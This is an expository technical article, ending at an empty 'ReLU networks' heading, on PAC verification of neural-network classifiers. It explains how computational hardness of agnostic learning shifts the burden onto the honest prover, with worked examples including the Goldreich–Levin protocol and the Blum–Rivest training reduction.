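# Computational hardness of agnostic learning for neural networks and the burden on the honest prover

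## What PAC verification asks of a prover and a verifier

PAC verification is a type of interactive proof about the quality of a machine-learning model. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard mathematical model of learning from examples. A prover has trained a classifier and claims that it is nearly as good as the best classifier in a stated class, such as the best neural network of a given size. A verifier has less data or less computing power and does not trust the prover. At the end, the verifier should either have a classifier that meets the claim or have rejected. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues introduced the idea in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020) with two uses in mind. A client could check a model bought from a company with a server farm, and a scientist could check a published analysis without repeating the whole experiment.

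Computer scientists have proved, under widely held assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can find a nearly best neural network on every data distribution. A prover that follows the protocol honestly seems to need such an algorithm. Whether this rules out a particular protocol depends on the exact wording of the claim, so the definitions come first.

### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives examples with known answers and must produce a rule that answers correctly on new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the task with a spam filter, which starts from e-mails that a user has labelled. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input, often a list of numbers, and y is the label, here 0 or 1. An unknown probability distribution D generates the pairs. A classifier h assigns a label to every possible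 input, and its loss L(h) is the probability that it errs on a new example from D. Its empirical loss is the fraction of examples it gets wrong in a finite sample.

Learning theorists compare a classifier's loss with the best loss achievable in a hypothesis class, a fixed set H of classifiers. They write opt for the lowest loss that any member of H reaches on D. One much-studied class is the set of halfspaces. A halfspace multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a flat boundary (a hyperplane) separates the inputs labelled 1 from those labelled 0. Networks of ReLU neurons form a richer class. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. In a network with one hidden layer, several ReLUs each receive the input, and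 a threshold unit turns their outputs into a label. With 100 inputs and 20 hidden units, the network has 2,041 adjustable numbers: 100 × 20 weights and 20 constants in the hidden layer, plus 20 weights and a threshold at the output.

If some member of the class fits the distribution perfectly, so that opt = 0, the problem is realizable. Agnostic learning drops that assumption. The labels may be noisy or follow a pattern that no member of the class can express, but the learner must still find a classifier with loss at most opt + ε for a chosen tolerance ε.

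The obvious strategy is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which draws a sample and picks the member of the class with the lowest empirical loss. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension d of the class, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With a sample on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε², the empirical loss of every member lies within ε of its true loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, so the chosen member's true loss is close to the lowest in the class. This bound does not cover the computing time needed to find that member. Trying every network is infeasible, because there are 2^65,312 of them if each of the 2,041 numbers takes up 32 bits.

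Two kinds of theorem suggest that no general shortcut exists. The first kind rests on NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, so a proof of NP-hardness is strong evidence that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, though perhaps only on rare and contrived ones. The second kind starts from a cryptographic assumption, a conjecture that a particular problem is hard even on randomly drawn instances, as a secure cipher requires. These theorems show that an efficient algorithm for learning the class could be used to solve that problem efficiently. One such problem is learning parity with noise,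 in which an algorithm sees random strings of bits and must find a hidden subset of positions. Each string is labelled by whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even, but some labels are flipped.

The scope of a hardness theorem often depends on what the learner may output. A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper one may output any efficiently computable classifier. NP-hardness theorems about learning typically concern proper learners, so an improper learner might still succeed. Cryptographic theorems usually rule out improper learners too. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) give an example in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*: if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), then no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class of all polynomial-size circuits. This holds even in the realizable case with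 uniformly random inputs, and even if the learner may make membership queries, which ask for the label of any input it chooses.

### Interactive proofs

An ordinary proof is a single message that the reader checks line by line. In an interactive proof, the prover and verifier exchange messages, and the verifier may toss coins that the prover cannot see. In a standard example, a prover convinces a colour-blind verifier that two balls differ in colour, although she cannot see the difference herself. She holds one ball in each hand, hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped. If the colours differ, the prover answers correctly every time. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right in all 20 of 20 rounds is about one in a million.

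The example has both properties that define an interactive proof. Completeness means that an honest prover, one that follows the protocol, convinces the verifier of a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that any prover, whatever its strategy or computing power, has only a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

### The definition

In PAC verification neither party has a full description of the distribution D. Each has some form of access to it, in the simplest version a supply of random labelled examples. The prover's access may be better than the verifier's; in one of the protocols that Goldwasser and colleagues built, the prover makes membership queries while the verifier sees random examples only. The parties exchange messages, and the verifier finally outputs either a classifier or "reject". A hypothesis class H is α-PAC verifiable, for a number α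 ≥ 1, if there is a verifier V and an honest prover P such that for every distribution D in the family under consideration and every choice of ε and δ:

- (completeness) after V interacts with P, V outputs a classifier with loss at most α·opt + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ;
- (soundness) after V interacts with any prover at all, the probability that V outputs a classifier with loss above α·opt + ε is at most δ.

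When α = 1, the target is opt + ε, as in agnostic learning. A larger α gives a weaker, multiplicative guarantee. The protocol is proper if every classifier the verifier outputs is in H.

Goldwasser and colleagues also require double efficiency, the condition that matters most for neural networks. The verifier and the honest prover must both have running times and sample sizes that are polynomial in 1/ε and log(1/δ), and perhaps in parameters of the class such as its VC dimension. Soundness must hold even against a dishonest prover with unlimited resources.

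The requirement that the guarantee hold for every distribution also matters. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) distinguishes distribution-free verification, where D may be anything, from a distribution-specific version in which the inputs follow a known distribution and only the labels can be arbitrary. When the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, a known algorithm based on polynomial regression learns halfspaces agnostically in polynomial time for any fixed ε, but the same task is intractable over arbitrary distributions under standard assumptions.

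### A provider, a client and a loss of 15%

As a running example, suppose a provider gives a client a classifier that takes 100 numerical inputs and errs on 15% of fresh examples. The provider claims that this error rate is at most 0.05 above that of the best network with 20 hidden ReLU units. The provider is the prover, the client is the verifier, H is the class of all such networks, ε is 0.05 and α is 1.

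The client can check the figure of 15% on her own. After the provider hands over the classifier, she draws m fresh labelled examples, which it can't have been fitted to, and counts the errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the empirical loss differs from the true loss by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2mt²). To be within 0.01 with 95% confidence, she needs 2·exp(−2m × 0.01²) ≤ 0.05, so m must be at least ln(40)/0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445 examples. Because she is testing one fixed classifier, this number doesn't depend on the size of the class and would be the same for a network with a billion weights.

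If the client knew that she was in the realizable case, this test would be enough. With opt = 0, the claim reduces to "the loss is at most 0.05", and she could accept whenever the empirical loss on her 18,445 examples is at most 0.04. A classifier with true loss above 0.05 would then pass with probability at most 5%, and one with true loss of 0.03 or less would pass with probability at least 95%. The classifier with 15% loss would fail. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the general form of this test, which uses on the order of 1/ε² examples, and note that it still works if opt is at most ε/2. Learning from scratch takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, and d can be arbitrarily large, so in the realizable case there is no upper limit on how many examples verification can save. In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, a lecture at MIT, Shafer (2026) says, "Realizable case is easy".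 This is true for the verifier, but the provider still has to find a network that fits.

Without the assumption that opt is near zero, testing the classifier on fresh examples is no longer enough to check the provider's claim. The claim is that 0.15 ≤ opt + 0.05, or equivalently that opt is at least 0.10, which is a statement about every network in the class, including those nobody has trained. Suppose that 12% of the labels in the population are wrong at random. Then no classifier can get below 12%, and the delivered one is excellent. Or suppose that the labels are clean and some setting of the 2,041 numbers reaches a loss of 3%. Then the delivered classifier is 12 points worse than the best, and the client should reject it. In both situations it errs on 15% of fresh examples, and testing it on a million more would not show which situation the client is in. Goldwasser and colleagues use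 the same figure to point out that a loss of 15% could be amazingly good for the class or very poor.

Shafer's lecture illustrates PAC verification with a sale. A seller asks a million dollars for a model with 80% accuracy on a validation set, and the buyer has to decide whether to accept. She can't decide from the accuracy alone, so Shafer advises comparing it with a benchmark. In PAC verification the benchmark is opt, and the hard part for the verifier is becoming convinced that opt is not much lower than the model's loss.

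A multiplicative guarantee weakens the requirement. With α = 2, the provider's claim becomes 0.15 ≤ 2·opt + 0.05, so opt need only be at least 0.05. This still requires every hypothesis in the class to have error at least 0.05.

The verifier also needs more data in the agnostic case. Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that for every hypothesis class of VC dimension d, a verifier that must work for all distributions needs at least on the order of √d/ε² random labelled examples, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows the distribution completely. Learning without a prover takes about d/ε² examples, so a prover can reduce the number the verifier needs by at most a factor of about √d. This saving is useful for a large class, and much of the research on PAC verification is about when it can be achieved. For neural networks, the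 more pressing problem is computing time, mainly the prover's.

### Why the burden falls on the honest prover

Cryptographers have long had protocols for delegating a computation, in which a server proves that it ran a given program correctly on a given input. A client could use one to check that the provider trained the network as promised. Goldwasser and colleagues find this insufficient, because the provider may have used skewed or low-quality data, which such a protocol cannot detect. Even if the data are good and the program runs correctly, the resulting network may be poor. Programmers usually train a network by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each chosen to reduce the error on the training data. Training can end in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although a distant setting would be far better.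 Goldwasser and colleagues require the verifier to reject such a network, "despite being the outcome of a correct computation".

This rule is strict, and it gives "honest prover" a technical meaning that differs from the everyday one. Most people would call a provider honest if it collected good data, trained carefully and reported the true loss, but that provider still fails if the training got stuck. (Mutreja and Shafer have since defined a milder notion, which measures the result against a named algorithm instead of the whole class.) Completeness requires that the honest prover can get the verifier to accept a good classifier on every distribution, including difficult ones. This rules out a verifier that always rejects, which would be perfectly sound. In the running case, if the best network has a loss of 3%, an honest prover has to get the client to a classifier with a loss of 8% or less,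 and a provider that only reaches 15% fails even if it admits that this is too high.

Without the requirement of double efficiency, PAC verification is no longer difficult, but it also loses most of its interest. Gur and colleagues showed this with a protocol that works for any finite hypothesis class. The verifier draws a labelled sample, large enough for empirical losses to be reliable across the class, and sends it to the prover. The prover returns a classifier and claims that no member of the class does noticeably better on that sample. The two then use Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's general protocol for delegated computation to check a very large calculation, which applies every member of the class to every example, finds the smallest number of errors, and compares it with the errors of the proposed classifier. Delegation is enough here because it checks the exhaustive search itself,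 on data that the verifier drew, so a network stuck in a bad local minimum would not pass.

The verifier's running time in this protocol grows only with the sample size and powers of the logarithm of the number of classifiers. For the networks in the running case, that logarithm is 65,312, which is large but manageable, so a sound protocol with an efficient verifier already exists for them. But the honest prover has to carry out the search, and its running time is polynomial in the number of classifiers, which is 2^65,312.

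Goldwasser and colleagues also have a protocol in which the verifier, rather than the prover, searches for a good hypothesis. The prover supplies labels for unlabelled inputs, and the verifier spot-checks some of them against labels she knows to be correct, then runs ERM on the labelled data. The verifier is efficient only if an efficient ERM algorithm for the class exists.

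## Testing whether a proposed protocol would be an efficient learner

In both protocols just described, one party has to search for a good network. A short argument shows that no protocol can avoid this, so theorems about the hardness of learning also apply to protocols.

### Running the two parties as one program

Suppose someone proposes a PAC verification protocol for a class H. The verifier V and the honest prover P are both efficient, and both see only random labelled examples. Anyone can turn the pair into a learning algorithm A:

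1. A draws random examples from D and gives some to V and the rest to P.
2. A runs V until V sends a message, copies the message to P, runs P until it replies, and continues in this way until the exchange ends.
3. If V outputs a classifier, A outputs the same one. If V rejects, A outputs some fixed classifier, such as the one that labels every input 0.

By completeness, V outputs a classifier with loss at most α·opt + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and so does A. This holds for every distribution that the protocol covers, so A is an agnostic learner for H with slack α. A uses m_V + m_P examples. It runs in time T_V + T_P, the sum of the two parties' running times, plus the time to copy messages, which is at most the time the parties took to write them. If both parties run in polynomial time, so does A. So if H has no efficient agnostic learner, it has no protocol of this kind in which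 both parties run in polynomial time.

The combined running time and sample count of the verifier and honest prover are informative even when they aren't polynomial. If every learner for H needs at least T steps and the verifier takes T_V, the honest prover needs at least roughly T − T_V. A verifier that does much less work than learning requires must therefore leave nearly all of it to the prover. The prover must also collect any examples needed for learning that the verifier doesn't.

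The argument never uses soundness, because A runs the honest prover itself and so never faces a dishonest one. A better proof system therefore doesn't avoid the hardness result. A shorter cryptographic proof or a trusted chip may change how V becomes convinced, but P must still get V to a good classifier. For example, *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) replaces the interaction with a certificate that any user can check later. The learner runs the computationally heavy training once and produces the certificate with little overhead. This is convenient for a provider with many clients, but the training time still counts toward T_P.

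The converse is trivial, because if an efficient agnostic learner for H exists, the verifier can run it on her own examples and ignore the prover. So when both parties see only random examples, a doubly efficient protocol exists exactly when an efficient learner does. Interaction can still save the verifier some data. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class of VC dimension d for which the verifier needs only about √d examples to reach a loss of 2·opt + ε, while learning to the same standard takes about d. Their honest prover is efficient, but only because the class is easy to learn. Gur and colleagues sometimes write the prover's running time as "learn", which makes this dependence explicit.

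### Matching a hardness theorem to a protocol

A hardness theorem rules out a protocol only if the combined program A is one of the learners the theorem covers. This depends on four features, and the theorem has to match the protocol on all of them.

| Feature of the protocol | Theorems that can rule it out | Theorems that do not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Proper output | Those against proper learners, and those against improper learners | None on this ground |
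| Improper output | Those against improper learners | Those against proper learners only |
| Works for every distribution | Those for arbitrary distributions, and those for any one fixed input distribution | None on this ground |
| Works for one fixed input distribution | Those for the same input distribution | Those whose hard cases use other input distributions |
| Loss at most opt + ε | Those against opt + ε, and those against α·opt + ε for any α | None on this ground |
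| Loss at most α·opt + ε | Those against the same α or a larger one, including all theorems for the realizable case | Those against opt + ε only |
| Random examples for both parties | Those against learners with random examples, and those against learners with membership queries | None on this ground |
| Membership queries for the prover | Those against learners with queries | Those against random examples only, if the input distribution is fixed |

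Hardness theorems for the realizable case apply to every α because α·opt is zero whenever opt is zero. The last row has a condition because queries do not help when the distribution is arbitrary.

The provider with the 20-unit network promises to return a network from the class with loss at most opt + 0.05, whatever data the client has, and both sides use random examples. This promise is the easiest in the table to refute, and a theorem that only rules out proper learners is enough to do so. If the provider may return any classifier, perhaps a much larger network, that theorem no longer applies and a sceptic needs one that rules out improper learners.

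Two cautions apply to every row. First, hardness theorems concern families of problems in which the number of inputs, and sometimes the number of neurons, grows without limit. They rule out a polynomial bound for the whole family. For a fixed size, such as 100 inputs and 20 units, they suggest that learning may be slow but don't give a running time. Second, the theorems concern worst cases, so a designer can legitimately promise completeness only on a narrower family of distributions that excludes the hard ones. The protocol then has to state that family, and the client needs some reason to think her data belong to it.

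### Letting the prover choose which inputs to label

The table leaves a gap for protocols in which the prover makes membership queries and the input distribution is fixed, and Goldwasser and colleagues' main protocol falls in this gap. The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and a fixed function f labels each string 0 or 1. The verifier sees only random strings with their labels.

The task is to find the parity (the odd-or-even rule of the noisy-parity problem, given by a set T of positions) that best matches f. The verifier can test any parity on her own examples by counting how often it agrees with f and how often it disagrees. The difference between the two fractions is called the Fourier coefficient of f at T. There are 2^n parities, too many to test one by one, so she needs a short list that is certain to include every "heavy" parity, meaning every one whose coefficient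 is at least some threshold τ in absolute value. At most 1/τ² parities can be heavy. She can test any extra entries on the list and discard them, but a dishonest prover could leave out the best parity.

Goldreich and Levin's 1989 algorithm finds the heavy parities by querying f. Flipping bit i of a string changes its parity exactly when i belongs to T, so comparing the parity before and after the flip shows whether i is in T. But the algorithm can query only f, which may agree with the parity on just 75% of strings. If it compared two values of f, each wrong a quarter of the time, the result could be wrong half the time. So it queries f only at the flipped string and guesses the parity of the original. To limit the number of guesses, it picks a few base strings and tries every combination of parities for them. Each combination also fixes the parity of every string formed by XORing base strings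 together (XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 where they differ). A few guesses therefore supply parities for thousands of strings, and for each position i, a majority vote over those strings determines whether i is in T.

In the interactive version the verifier runs this algorithm and the prover makes the queries. Each round has four steps.

1. The verifier takes m of her labelled examples and picks a secret position i* at random. She flips bit i* in each example and considers the set S of all strings that she can form by XORing the results together. She sends the prover a random set of base strings that generates S.
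2. The prover takes every string in S, flips each of its n bits in turn, queries f at every resulting string and sends back all the labels.
3. Flipping bit i* back restores the verifier's own examples, so the prover has unknowingly labelled those too. The verifier compares the labels with hers and rejects if any differ.
4. The verifier tries every combination of parities for the base strings, takes the majority votes and adds the resulting sets of positions to her list.

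Here m is only about log₂(40n/τ⁴). With 100-bit strings and τ = 0.5, which corresponds to a parity that matches 75% of the labels, m is 16. The set S then has up to 65,536 strings, and the prover returns about 6.6 million labels, 16 of which the verifier already has.

The prover cannot tell which labels the verifier knows. Suppose that, for some position i, it falsifies more than a fraction τ/4 of the labels for strings with bit i flipped. The verifier's secret position is i with probability 1/n, and if it is, one of her examples exposes a lie with probability at least τ/4. Her chance of catching the prover in a single round is therefore at least τ/(4n), or about one in 800 in this example, so she repeats the procedure a few thousand times. If the prover falsifies no more than a fraction τ/4 of the labels for any position, the majority votes are still right often enough for the list to be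 complete after all the rounds. In total, the verifier uses on the order of (n/τ)·log(n/τ)·log(1/δ) random examples, and the honest prover uses on the order of (n³/τ⁵)·log(1/δ) queries. The parties can run all the rounds in parallel, so they exchange only two messages.

This protocol verifies parities with a guarantee of opt + ε, even though computer scientists believe that learning them from noisy random examples is hard. Feldman (2009), in *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, gives the running time of the best known algorithm as 2^O(n/log n) and notes that the problem is equivalent to decoding random linear codes, a long-standing open problem. This is consistent with the derivation above, because a program that runs both parties makes membership queries, and the belief about noisy parities concerns learners that cannot make them. The client ends up with a classifier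 that she probably could not have computed from her own data. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the method to every function that is a weighted sum of a few parities, a class that includes decision trees. The extended protocol is improper, because its output may be a sum of more parities than the class allows.

The protocol depends on both parties seeing the same labels. If an honest prover's labels differed from the verifier's on 5% of inputs, all 16 checks would succeed in only 44% of rounds, and over thousands of rounds the verifier would almost certainly reject. Researchers have begun to work on this. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) allows the two parties to get different results on the same input, and it reports concurrent work on PAC verification in which each party has its own noisy view of the data.

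### Juntas and constant-depth circuits

Gur and colleagues improved this protocol and extended the approach to other classes. To find the t heaviest parities up to an error of ε, their verifier needs a number of random examples that is polynomial in t/ε and does not depend on n. They also found a general way for a verifier to have the prover answer her queries. The verifier draws one random labelled example, puts it at a random place in her list of Q queries, generates the other queries to fit around it, and sends the list to the prover. A prover that falsifies one answer goes undetected with probability 1 − 1/Q, so the verifier repeats the test on the order of Q times. The method works if she can fix all her queries in advance and if each query, taken alone, looks like a random input. It requires on the order of Q² random examples.

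They applied it to k-juntas, functions that depend on only k of the n input bits, where those k bits are unknown. Some algorithms use queries to estimate opt directly for juntas. They test whether opt lies below one value or above a slightly higher one, then narrow the range by binary search. With an estimate of opt, the verifier can check the prover's proposal by comparing its error with that estimate. Under the uniform distribution, she needs 2^k·poly(k/ε) random examples, again independent of n, and the guarantee is additive.

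The honest prover has to run a junta learner. About k·2^k·log(n)/ε² random examples are enough, but the running time may be a problem. An exhaustive search tries every set of k positions, or about 75 million sets for k = 5 and n = 100 and about 8 trillion for k = 5 and n = 1,000. Queries can reduce the running time too. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) cites algorithms that use queries to learn k-juntas in time poly(n)·2^O(k) under the uniform distribution.

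The most ambitious of Gur and colleagues' protocols is for AC0[2], the class of functions computed by polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits with AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates. It uses a membership-query learner from *Agnostic Learning from Tolerant Natural Proofs*, by Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues. A similar agnostic learner that used only random examples would also solve the noisy-parity problem in quasi-polynomial time, so the prover again gives the verifier something it probably couldn't get from random examples alone.

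The results are much weaker than for juntas. Both parties run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows something like n^(log n), or about 2 × 10^13 at n = 100. The guarantee is multiplicative, with α a power of log n. If α were (log₂ n)², it would be about 44 at n = 100, so with opt at 1% the verifier might have to accept a hypothesis with a loss of 44%, close to the 50% of random guessing. The protocol also needs opt not to be vanishingly small, and its output is improper.

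Gur and colleagues have a conditional version for richer classes, including constant-depth circuits of threshold gates, which are neural networks made of threshold neurons. It would run in sub-exponential time with α equal to a small power of n, but it requires an efficient algorithm that can distinguish functions close to the class from a sizeable share of all functions. Cryptographic assumptions suggest that no such algorithm exists for threshold circuits, and learning sufficiently deep networks appears to be hard even with queries.

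### Queries do not help when the distribution is arbitrary

All these protocols assume that the inputs are uniformly random bit strings. A provider whose promise covers any data the client might have cannot assume this, and Feldman proved that membership queries don't help in that case. If an algorithm can use membership queries to learn a class agnostically under every distribution, another algorithm can do the same with only random examples and take little longer.

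In the proof, the new algorithm simulates the query learner's access to examples and labels. It draws a large enough random sample and removes contradictory pairs, in which the same input appears once with each label. (Every classifier errs on exactly one member of such a pair, so removing the pairs doesn't change which classifier is best.) It then runs the query learner, drawing each random example from the remaining sample. When the learner queries an input in that sample, the algorithm looks up the label, and it answers 1 for any other input.

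That answer is invented, but the learner's guarantee still holds because it covers every distribution and every labelling, including the uniform distribution on this sample and the labelling that gives 1 to everything else. The learner must therefore find a classifier whose loss on the sample is within ε/2 of the best in the class. The sample is large enough for losses on it to be close to true losses, so the classifier is also nearly best on D. This requires on the order of (d·log(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² extra examples, where d is the VC dimension of the class together with the classifiers that the learner may output. Feldman remarks that the proof also works for multiplicative guarantees, and since the output comes from the same set as before, a proper learner stays proper.

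If a doubly efficient protocol works for all distributions and has a querying prover, running both parties as one program gives a query learner for all distributions. The simulation then turns this into an efficient learner from random examples. Any theorem that rules out such a learner also rules out the protocol, which explains the condition in the last row of the table.

Queries do help when the distribution is fixed. Feldman showed that if one-way functions exist, some class can be agnostically learned under the uniform distribution with queries but not from random examples. In a simplified version of his construction, each input has two halves, and the label is the XOR of a pseudorandom bit computed from the first half and a secret parity of the second half. Random examples almost never share a first half, so their labels look like coin tosses. A learner with queries can keep the pseudorandom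 bit constant by fixing the first half and varying only the second, then recover the secret parity with Goldreich and Levin's algorithm.

A provider that wants to rely on queries therefore needs a known input distribution and a way to label arbitrary inputs. Feldman describes queries as modeling access to an expert or the ability to run experiments. For example, a chemist may be able to synthesize and test whichever compound the algorithm selects. But if the 100 numbers describe a loan applicant and the label records whether she repaid, a query may describe an applicant who never existed, and then nobody can supply the label.

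### Moving the search to the verifier

Query delegation seems to avoid the hardness of agnostic learning because the verifier runs ERM herself and the honest prover does no learning. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that unlabelled inputs are easy to obtain and that a fixed function f determines the labels. The verifier hides k inputs whose labels she knows at random positions among many more unlabelled ones, and the prover has to label them all.

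The client needs to check the labels of k = 4·ln(2/δ)/ε examples, which is 296 when ε and δ are both 0.05. If the prover falsifies more than ε/4 of the labels, or 1.25%, the chance that all 296 checks miss the false labels is below 2.5%. If the prover falsifies fewer, ERM still finds a classifier within ε of the best. The number of checks does not depend on the class, but the total number of inputs does. For a class of VC dimension 2,000, that total is on the order of 13 million, ignoring constant factors, so the client avoids nearly all of the labelling.

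The client saves no computing time, because T_V now includes the search for the best network on 13 million examples. The same hardness theorems still apply to T_V + T_P. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client might reduce her running time by using a general-purpose protocol to delegate the ERM computation, but the prover would then have to do the search instead.

The same accounting explains why query delegation fails for parities although the interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol succeeds. In query delegation, the prover labels a random sample, and computer scientists believe that learning parities from noisy random samples is hard. The Goldreich–Levin verifier asks about a set of strings whose structure makes her own computation easy.

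### A prover that already holds a good network

Real providers have already trained their network when a client calls, perhaps at enormous cost or with luck, and want only to prove that it is good. In the formal definition, the honest prover starts with only access to the data, but a designer could relax this and give it information in advance. Bun and colleagues do something similar when they give their honest prover a complete description of the input distribution. They study only how many samples the verifier needs and do not try to limit the prover's resources, so their protocols don't guarantee an efficient prover.

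Suppose the honest prover is given a nearly best network and must convince the verifier in polynomial time. The combined program is no longer a learner, because it needs the network as an input. We can still derive a consequence from it, this time using soundness.

The test gives the prover a network that outputs 0 on every input and runs the protocol on two kinds of data. In the first case, the labels are fair coin tosses, independent of the inputs. Every classifier then has a loss of exactly 1/2, so the prover's network is as good as any other and meets the completeness condition. The verifier therefore almost always accepts some classifier, whose loss must be 1/2. In the second case, some network in the class produces the labels without error, so opt = 0. The prover's network may now be far from the best, but soundness holds whatever the prover does, so the verifier almost always either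 rejects or outputs a classifier with loss at most ε. The verifier's decision and the accepted classifier's loss on a few fresh examples show which case it was.

An efficient protocol of this kind would therefore distinguish random labels from labels that a network produced. The proofs of many cryptographic hardness theorems show that no efficient algorithm can do this for the class they cover. Where such a theorem holds, even a prover that already has the best network cannot be efficient on all distributions. The same reasoning rules out an efficient algorithm for estimating opt, which the junta protocol relied on. NP-hardness of finding a good network does not by itself rule these out, because random labels and network labels may still be easy to tell apart.

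The obstacle is the comparison with every other network in the class. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* deals with statistical claims about a given model. For these claims, the honest prover needs only on the order of 1/g² evaluations of the model, where g is a precision parameter, so the model's owner can produce the proof directly.

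## Checking whether training the network is NP-hard

A hardness theorem for proper learners is enough to rule out a protocol that must output a member of the class. For neural networks, many of these theorems concern the training problem, which involves no probability. Its input is a network architecture and a finite list of labelled points. The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights gives the right output on every point or, in a more general version, keeps the total error within a target.

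### A network with two hidden neurons

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied one of the smallest networks with a hidden layer. Its n inputs, each 0 or 1, feed two threshold neurons, and a third threshold neuron turns their outputs into a label. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether such a network can fit a given list of examples is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard and in NP.

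Their proof is a reduction. It turns any instance of a problem already known to be NP-complete into a training set that the network can fit exactly when the original instance has a solution. The known problem is set splitting. Given a ground set and a collection of its subsets, the task is to divide the ground set into two groups so that no subset in the collection lies entirely within one group. The training set has one input for each element of the ground set and three types of point:

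- the origin, with label 1;
- for each element i, the point with a single 1 in position i, with label 0;
- for each subset in the collection, the point with 1s in the positions of its elements, with label 1.

In one instance, the ground set is {1, 2, 3} and the collection contains only the subset {1, 2, 3}. Dividing the ground set into {1} and {2, 3} solves it. To turn this solution into weights, we assign one group to each hidden neuron. The neuron has weight −1 for every element in its group and weight n, here 3, for every other element, and it fires when the weighted sum exceeds −1/2. The weights are therefore (−1, 3, 3) and (3, −1, −1). The output neuron computes AND, so the network outputs 1 only if both hidden neurons fire.

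| Point | Label | −x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃ | 3x₁ − x₂ − x₃ | Both above −1/2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 3 | No |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 3 | −1 | No |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 | −1 | No |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 1 | Yes |

The network gets all five points right. The same construction works for any solvable instance, because every subset has at least one element outside each group. That element adds n to the sum, and the other elements can subtract at most n − 1.

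Conversely, suppose two hidden neurons and an AND fit the data. Each single-element point has label 0, so at least one neuron fails to fire on it. Put the element in group 1 if the first neuron fails to fire and in group 2 otherwise. Both neurons fire on the origin, where every weighted sum is 0, so both thresholds are negative. If a subset lay entirely in group 1, the first neuron's weight on each element of the subset would be below its negative threshold. The sum of these weights would be below the threshold too, so the neuron would fail to fire on the subset's point, which has label 1. The same argument applies to group 2 and the second neuron, so no subset lies within a single group and the groups solve the instance. For example, the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} have no solution, because dividing three elements into two groups always leaves some pair together. Two hidden neurons and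 an AND therefore cannot fit the seven points that come from these pairs.

However, a network whose output neuron computes OR could fit them. If one hidden neuron fires when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is below 1/2 and the other when it is above 3/2, the network classifies all seven points correctly. Blum and Rivest ruled this out by adding three inputs and six points. On the new inputs, the points (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have label 1, and (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) have label 0. An OR network would need two planes that together cut off all three points with label 1 (these two and the origin) from the four with label 0. But the midpoint of any two of the three is also the midpoint of two points with label 0. For example, (1/2, 0, 1/2) is halfway between (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and also halfway between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A single plane can therefore cut off only one of the three,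 so two planes are not enough. An AND network can still fit everything if its hidden neurons have weights (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) on the new inputs. The worked example now has 11 points and six inputs.

### From training to learning

An honest prover has to find a classifier that does well on a distribution rather than on a fixed list of points. The two problems are connected because a list of points can itself serve as the distribution. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) use this step for squared error in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*. The argument for the probability of a wrong label is as follows.

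Let D be the uniform distribution on a training set of m points. Anyone who has the training set can draw examples from D by picking points at random. A network that gets j of the points wrong has loss j/m. A proper agnostic learner run on D with ε below 1/m, such as 1/(m + 1), solves the training problem exactly. If the best network makes j errors, the learner's network has loss at most j/m + ε, which is less than (j + 1)/m, so it also makes at most j errors. In the 11-point example with ε = 1/12, even one error would give a loss of 1/11, which is too high.

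The learner may fail with probability δ, but counting the errors of its output shows whether it found a perfect fit, and repeated runs make failure unlikely. An efficient proper learner for the three-node network would therefore give an efficient randomized algorithm for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists consider impossible. A doubly efficient proper protocol for this class would have the same consequence, because one program could run both parties. Weakening the guarantee to α·opt + ε doesn't help, because opt is 0 whenever the set-splitting instance has a solution.

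The argument uses a tolerance ε that shrinks as the training set grows, and a learner whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε. Double efficiency requires such a running time, so the conclusion holds for protocols that meet the full definition. If a provider promises only a fixed tolerance of 0.05, the argument covers only training sets of fewer than 20 points, which are too small to be hard. Ruling out a fixed tolerance requires a theorem showing that even getting within a constant fraction of the best possible fit is hard. Blum and Rivest cite such a result by Judd, who proved that training remains NP-complete even if the network need only be right on two-thirds of the examples. However, his networks have irregular connections and a number of hidden neurons that grows with the number of inputs.

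### ReLU networks

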